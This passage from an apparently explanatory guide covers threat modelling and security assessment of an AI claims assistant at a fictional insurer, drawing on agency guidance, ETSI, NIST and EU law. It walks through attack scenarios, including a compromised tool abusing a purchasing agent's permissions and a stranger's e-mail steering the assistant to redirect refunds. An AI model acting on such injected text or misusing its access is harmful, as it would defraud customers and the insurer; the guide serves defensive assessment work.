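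Government guidance is advisory. In 2024, guidance from the NSA and six other agencies recommended requiring a threat model from an AI system's primary developer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote its successor, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends that organisations do their own threat modelling when they plan to deploy an AI agent. This suits the insurer better than relying on the developer's threat model, because the model's host can't assess a refund tool it has never seen. The guidance also recommends regular third-party reviews of architectures with high privileges, policies that define who owns each risk, and a phased deployment in which the system gradually gains access and autonomy.

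The insurer will find it much harder to follow the agencies' recommendation to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because the claims assistant reads about people's injuries and pays out money. Even if the assessment passed every check in the table, the system would still go against this advice. The director is free to approve the system anyway, but she should record that she is departing from the advice and why.

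The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where an error could do serious harm. The insurer can often recover a mistaken €200 refund, but it can't take back an e-mail containing another customer's medical details. By these criteria, replies that draw on past claims need approval more than small refunds do, yet the insurer requires a clerk's approval only for refunds.

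According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security and system architectures. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that starts from unsafe actions, but offer no measurements of how well it works on AI agents. An assessment therefore can't certify that the system is secure, and accepting one means deciding that the known risks are tolerable.

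NIST's control overlays for AI are still unfinished. NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, it listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January 2026 outline for predictive AI. It listed no draft of the two planned overlays closest to the claims assistant, which cover language-model assistants and single AI agents. If a supplier claims to comply with "the NIST AI overlays", the director should ask which document it means. In the meantime, SAFE-AI can help her team choose controls from the existing catalogue.

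### What an outside assessor needs to see

An outside assessor needs enough access to check the insurer's statements against the system itself. This means access to the orchestrator's code and settings, a current export of its account permissions, several complete prompts from traces, the contract with the model's host, and earlier test results and incident reports. The assessor also needs a copy of the system to attack and an hour with the clerks, who know which warnings people ignore.

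Even a cooperative client may not have all the evidence. Some testers in Singapore's pilot, for instance, had no detailed traces to work with. The assessor should report missing traces as a fault in the system, since the insurer would need them to investigate a fraudulent refund.

The host is likely to be less open than the insurer. It will usually keep the model's parameters, training data and filter details secret, for some good reasons. A detailed description of a filter would help people get around it. ETSI itself recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs would let customers reconstruct its non-public parts.

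Other information would help the insurer with little risk to the host. ETSI recommends that developers document the system's intended scope and limitations, guardrails, data retention time, suggested review frequency and potential failure modes, and that they share test findings with operators. These are all "should" provisions, so a host can refuse to provide this information and still conform to the standard. But the standard requires an operator that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it, even though the operator knows less about the model than the host does.

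EU law will give some customers more leverage. The amended rules require the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. If a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine.

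The second rule doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a host could do with a sentence in its terms of use. Both rules take effect only when the other high-risk duties do, and neither helps a customer whose system isn't high-risk.

An assessor with partial access should write down what they saw, what someone told them and what they could not check. "We found no evidence that the host keeps prompts" is a bad sentence, because it would be equally true if the assessor had inspected the host's deletion records or had never been allowed to ask. The most useful conclusions are those that hold however the hidden part behaves. In the invented case, the assessor might write:

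| Question | What the assessor saw | What the assessor could not see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger get a refund without a claim? | The payment service's rules, and tests of them with mismatched orders | The model's training and the host's filters | The payment service rejected every such order, so this control does not depend on the model |
| Are the deadlines in replies correct? | 3,000 sampled replies with no wrong deadline | How the next model version will behave | Probably fewer than one reply in 1,000 is wrong; this finding lapses when the version changes |
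| Can the host's staff read customers' e-mails? | A clause in the contract | The host's access controls and logs | No conclusion; the director must accept the risk or send the host less data |

The last row gives the director a choice, even though it may look like a failure by the assessor. The insurer could remove names and bank details from each prompt before it leaves the insurer's network, which would make the host's secrecy about its access controls matter less.

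### Changes that reopen the assessment

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries a trusted identity. The scenario illustrates how an assessment that was accurate at deployment can be wrong a year later.

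| Change | What it can invalidate | Smallest sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every measured success or error rate | Repeat the prepared attacks and ordinary cases, then let testers revise the attacks |
| New tool | The list of possible actions and the largest loss | Add its flows, threat records and attack paths |
| New data source | The list of people who can put text in front of the model | Find out who can write to it, and update the table of flows |
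| New user group | The purpose, expected behaviour and tested languages | Revise the environment record and look for new accidents |
| New permission | Any control that relied on its absence | Search the threat records for such controls |
| Incident or near miss | The ranking, or an assumption | Find the entry that was wrong |

ETSI recommends that developers repeat security testing after a major update, as they would for a new model, but it doesn't define "major". The host may call an update minor even though it changes how the model responds to hidden instructions. The insurer would do better to retest every version before using it. The 30 days' notice in its contract leaves enough time to repeat the full set of tests.

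Changes to most settings need much less work. If every changed timeout led to a meeting, people would soon stop reporting changes. A developer can first check whether the change lets anyone new write to the prompt, lets the system do anything new, or weakens a control that a threat record relies on. If it does none of these, a line in the change log is enough.

At the fictional insurer, policyholders who have switched banks complain that the new payment check blocks their refunds. A developer proposes letting the assistant update the account number on the policy record when a customer writes in. The change looks harmless because it needs only one new permission and the model stays the same.

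However, the payment check compares the account on each refund order with the account on the policy record. If a stranger's e-mail can change that record, the stranger can make the two match. For example, the other driver in an accident knows that a claim is open and could redirect the refund to their own account, while the insurer believed it had paid the policyholder.

The assessor adds flow 20, from the action handler to the policy software. This also changes flows 4 and 5, which carry policy records, because the new permission would let anyone, not just staff, shape the content of those records. An attacker would no longer need a policy of their own, so the base score of the refund path rises from 6.5 back to 7.5. The team confirms the problem in the test copy and rejects the proposal. Instead, the assistant will pass such requests to a clerk, who will phone the customer on the number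 on file before changing the account. The reassessment takes half a day because the team reopens only the parts that the new flow affects.

This process depends on somebody reporting the change, so the insurer also needs scheduled reviews. Neither ETSI nor the allied agencies give an interval. The insurer could automatically compare its current permissions and settings with the approved ones every week, and have a person review the full threat model once a year. The weekly comparison would find a permission that someone granted during an outage and forgot to remove. The yearly review is useful because the comparison wouldn't find a new kind of attack.

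### The cost for small teams, and the paperwork objection

A company with three developers can't do everything described here. In Singapore's pilot, testing alone often took weeks. A small team may reasonably decide to spend that time on the product instead.

The simplest way to reduce assessment work is to give the system less to do. If the assistant has no refund tool, the team doesn't need to write a refund threat record, test the payment service or find someone to accept the loss. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping a low-value process.

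If the system does need its tools, a small team could start with one diagram, a list of everyone who can put text in the prompt, the actual permissions of each account, and the five worst threats, each with an owner and a test. If this takes two people two days, their 32 hours at €80 an hour would cost €2,560, about half of what a fraudster could take from the insurer in one day at the €5,000 limit. The work would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss, although the team would never know whether it had. For a tool that only drafts text for the team's own staff, an hour with the diagram may be enough.

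Official texts make some allowance for size. Under the amended AI Act, small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which reduces the writing but not the required level of protection. ETSI allows operators to consider cost when choosing controls. NIST's overlays will be optional for a company like the insurer, and NIST expects organisations to adopt whichever suggestions apply to them.

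The stronger objection is that people fill in the threat model template and a manager signs it, but the system doesn't change. There is some evidence for this, since researchers found the entry points missing from Microsoft's diagrams only when they compared the diagrams with the code. Legal duties could make this worse, because a company that needs a file for a regulator can buy one from a consultant who has never seen the system run.

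Supporters of threat modelling can plausibly reply that a document's value depends on the checks attached to it. If a record names a test, running the test can show that the record is wrong, and the permissions it lists can be exported automatically instead of written from memory. Connecting the records to a ticketing system, as the developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted, would put each threat in the same queue as the team's other work. But this reply describes how a careful team would behave, and nobody seems to have measured whether teams that link threats to tests have fewer incidents than teams that only fill in the form.

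The director can best guard against an assessment that is only paperwork by asking what it changed. The insurer's assessment led to several changes, including the daily refund limit and the payment check. If a system accepts text from strangers and pays out money, and its assessment changed nothing, either the designers were unusually careful or the assessor wasn't thorough. The director can usually tell which by asking for the last three tests that failed.
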